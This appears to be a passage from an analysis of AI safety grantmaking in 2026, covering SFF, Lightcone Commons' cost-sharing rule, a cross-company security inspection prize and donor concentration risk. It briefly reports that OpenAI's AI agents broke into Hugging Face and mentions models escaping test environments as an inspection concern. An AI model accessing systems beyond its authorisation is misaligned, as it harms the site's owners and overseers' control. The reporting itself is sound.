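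Many small projects still can't find money. In 2026 a new programme called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Its reviewers endorsed 91, but it funded only 33 of those. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI that accepts correction from people, funded eight projects in its first round out of more than 100 applicants. Some of the rejected projects were surely weak, but grantmaking.ai's reviewers endorsed 58 that it didn't fund, which suggests that good applicants are missing out too.

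SFF helps only some of these applicants, because it doesn't fund individuals applying on their own and its median grant in 2026 was about $330,000. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, reaches many more beginners. It had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November, nearly all in 2026. It decides on its smallest grants in about five days. SFF is probably most useful to small organisations that have outgrown grants of that size but don't yet have a large funder.

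Early money can matter a great deal. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives the example of Timaeus, a research group that started with $143,000 from four of Manifund's grantmakers in August 2023. It grew and later merged with Resolution, the group that Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million. Manifund chose this success for a fundraising appeal, so it is weak evidence of how typical grants turn out. Timaeus might also have found its first funding elsewhere.

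Timaeus shows how extra money can do less good as a recipient grows. SFF's 2026 list includes up to $829,000 for Timaeus. That could be a lot for an independent group, but it is about 0.5 per cent of the grant to Resolution. If Timaeus can now draw on that grant, SFF's money probably does less good there than it would at a group with no other large donor.

SFF can also pay for unusual ideas. SFC is offering a prize of $5–20 million to AI companies that start inspecting each other's security before they release new models. Inspectors would look for risks such as a model escaping from its test environment, and an independent body would supervise the inspectors. Tallinn will give at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million. The prize reaches $20 million if other donors give $10 million.

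A prize of that size is tiny for a company like Anthropic, so the money alone is unlikely to persuade it to let a rival inspect its systems. But an agreed procedure and a public reason to start may help companies that already want inspections. If the prize leads to even one serious inspection, it could do more good than many ordinary grants totaling the same amount. If nobody claims it, Tallinn can spend the money on something else.

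### Does SFF support groups that other funders avoid?

Some supporters of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) think it matters more than its size suggests because it funds groups that larger donors find too radical or too strange. The 2026 results offer some support for this. Of the 115 grants on SFF's list, 45 have no money from Moskovitz. They add up to about $15 million, a quarter of the total, and include the grants to METR and the AI Futures Project.

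But this doesn't show that Moskovitz or Coefficient Giving avoids these groups. He may have thought they had enough money, or Coefficient Giving may already support some of them directly. He also funded some risky choices through SFF, such as PauseAI Global, which has $480,000 from him.

If Coefficient Giving's staff would have turned PauseAI down, SFF's most important effect in 2026 may have been on Moskovitz's money rather than Tallinn's, because different people decided where it went. But the list of grants doesn't show which of Moskovitz's grants Coefficient Giving would have made anyway.

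Other grants clearly do not fill a funding gap. FAR AI can receive up to $875,000 from the round, but it already had more than $30 million in commitments, so it does not depend on SFF.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund is better evidence that institutions avoid some kinds of work. For years it gave $5–6 million annually, often to individual researchers. In August 2026 it announced it was closing, partly because of friction within its parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. SFF funds companies and political work, so it can help fill part of that gap.

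In September Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, said SFC had not gone ahead with some applications that the evaluators had recommended. SFC says it does not want to work with people who spread calls for violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. On 3 October SFF withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth because of public statements it found objectionable.

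Refusing to support violence is easy to defend, but the rule about public debate is much less clear, because even an accurate campaign against an AI company could inflame people if it is harsh. SFC consulted nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed proposals in 2026. It says their opinions were not binding and its earlier messages had wrongly suggested they could veto grants. An applicant with an angry message could still win money from SFF, but a keen Recommender's support may not be enough.

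SFF is also a poor choice for groups that won't take money from donors with a large financial interest in AI, because most of Tallinn's wealth is in Anthropic shares. Groups that object only to taking money from AI companies themselves could still accept his money.

The Astralis Foundation comes closer to what such a group might want. It pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Two of the groups it supports evidently don't insist on money with no links to AI, since they also have grants from Tallinn in the 2026 round. The Singapore AI Safety Hub's grant is worth up to $970,000, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance's is worth up to $281,000.

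### What happens if AI shares fall?

Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of the companies being examined. OpenAI, for example, brought in Redwood Research as one of two groups to investigate after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Redwood's main grant comes from Coefficient Giving, and much of the new money Berger expects would come from AI shares.

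A fall in those shares could hurt many donors at once, which makes having several donors less of a safeguard for a charity. If each of three donors independently has a 10 per cent chance of stopping within two years, the charity has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all three. But if all three hold the same shares and would stop only if these crashed, that chance is 10 per cent, the same as with one donor.

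The 10 per cent is only an illustration, though a commenter on Chen's questions for grantmakers reported getting the same figure for the chance of a crash from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Neither guess is strong evidence, but a charity planning several years of work should take such a risk seriously. It could keep a larger reserve or look for donors whose money comes from other industries.

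Groups that depend on AI money may also hesitate to criticise AI companies. A researcher whose salary depends on someone with Anthropic shares might soften a report on Anthropic without being asked. This pressure is hard to measure because readers see only the final report. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both funded PauseAI, whose success would harm every leading AI company. That is good evidence that they tolerate fierce criticism of the industry, but it can't show what more cautious groups leave unsaid.

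Coefficient Giving has tried to reduce its conflict of interest. When it or Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invests in an AI or biosecurity company, the shares go by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so Coefficient Giving doesn't profit if its policy work helps those companies. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't cover any AI shares that Moskovitz owns himself.

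Tallinn's giving is still exposed to this problem. If a crash in Anthropic's shares led him to give less, grantees would struggle to replace his money because other AI investors would have lost money too.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn tied his giving commitment for 2020–2024 to the price of another volatile asset, the cryptocurrency ether. He published an overview of his giving for each of those years. SFF's yearly totals grew more than sevenfold over that period, though they include other donors and leave out some of his gifts.

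Tallinn's pledge has ended, and he does not appear to have replaced it with another yearly minimum. His recent promises are for particular projects, such as the inspection prize, so SFF's grantees can't use a public rule to estimate what he will give in 2027. A new pledge would help them plan, even if it again depended on the price of an asset. If he promised to give away 1 per cent of his fortune each year, he would give €155 million in the first year, based on the estimate of €15.5 billion. That is more than four times what he committed to the 2026 Main Round.

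### Lightcone Commons and the wish to give last

In July 2026 Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that helps donors fund projects together. He and his team at Lightcone Infrastructure had worked on the S-Process software with SFC and Andrew Critch.

Lightcone Commons compares charity with investment to explain the problem the platform addresses. Investors want to back a good company early, when each dollar buys a larger share of it. Donors would rather wait, because if someone else pays for a project they like, they can spend their own money on something only they care about.

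Imagine two donors with $1 million each. Both like a laboratory that needs $1 million, and each thinks it would do 3 units of good. Each also has a favourite charity that would do 2 units of good with $1 million, but which the other donor considers worthless. Their choices lead to these results, as each donor sees them:

| Who pays for the laboratory | Good according to A | Good according to B |
|---|---|---|
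| A pays everything | 3 | 5 |
| B pays everything | 5 | 3 |
| They split the cost | 4 | 4 |
| Nobody pays | 2 | 2 |

Each donor does best if the other pays. But if both wait, the laboratory gets nothing, which is the result both like least. They can avoid this by splitting the cost. SFF's matching pledges are another attempt to solve this problem.

Under the cost-sharing rule in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), donors rank the projects they want to fund and state how much each project should get, or they defer to evaluators who do this for them. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

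Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and another $5 million. The first wants a project to receive up to $100,000 and the second up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the first donor pays about $67,000 and the second about $33,000. The second donor then pays the last $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,000. The second donor pays more despite having a smaller budget because they want the project to receive a larger grant.

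Donors still have reasons to hold back under the rule. As in the S-Process, they can save money by pretending not to care about a project that someone else will pay for. A billionaire who brings only $1 million to the round also pays a smaller share of each project's funding than a less wealthy donor who brings $5 million. The rule doesn't apply to donors who stay outside the platform and wait to see what it funds.

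But Lightcone Commons makes bargaining easier. Donors can see almost all the evaluations and simulate how the bill would be split before they commit anything. If one donor changes their budget at the end, the others can respond. The round closes only when everyone has approved their final grants. Anyone who fails to pay within two months of that may not take part again.

The platform adds a 5 per cent fee to each grant, 3 per cent for itself and 2 per cent for the evaluators. On $45 million of grants, the fee would total up to $2.25 million, though large donors pay a lower rate. Fifteen evaluators would share up to $900,000 of that, or $60,000 each on average. Paying evaluators should attract people who can't afford to work for nothing, but it also gives them a reason to tell donors that plenty of projects are worth funding.

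Habryka left several parts of SFF's process out of Lightcone Commons. Applicants don't need a Speculation Grant to compete on equal terms, individuals can apply on their own, matching pledges get no automatic boost, and there are no special tracks. SFF's tracks had become a poor guide to its spending. In 2026 its Freedom Recommenders allotted $31.22 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million, while the Main Track allotted only $13.49 million. Like the S-Process, Lightcone Commons gives donors and evaluators no way to block each other's grants, so one enthusiast can get a harmful project funded.

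The first round outgrew its original estimate of $15–25 million, and by 1 November the platform expected it to reach about $45 million. Tallinn had offered $10 million on condition that other donors gave at least as much, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. The platform has since decided the grants and published a report on them. One recipient, the forecasting site Manifold Markets, said it had won $275,000.

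Lightcone Commons makes applying easier, but it doesn't yet give applicants a fully independent alternative to SFF. The two share their best-known donors, and some Lightcone Commons evaluators, including Zvi Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, have served as SFF Recommenders. An applicant these people dislike may therefore be turned down by both. Applicants who can convince them may not have to wait for SFF's next annual round, because Lightcone Commons plans to close its second round in mid-December and then hold one every month.
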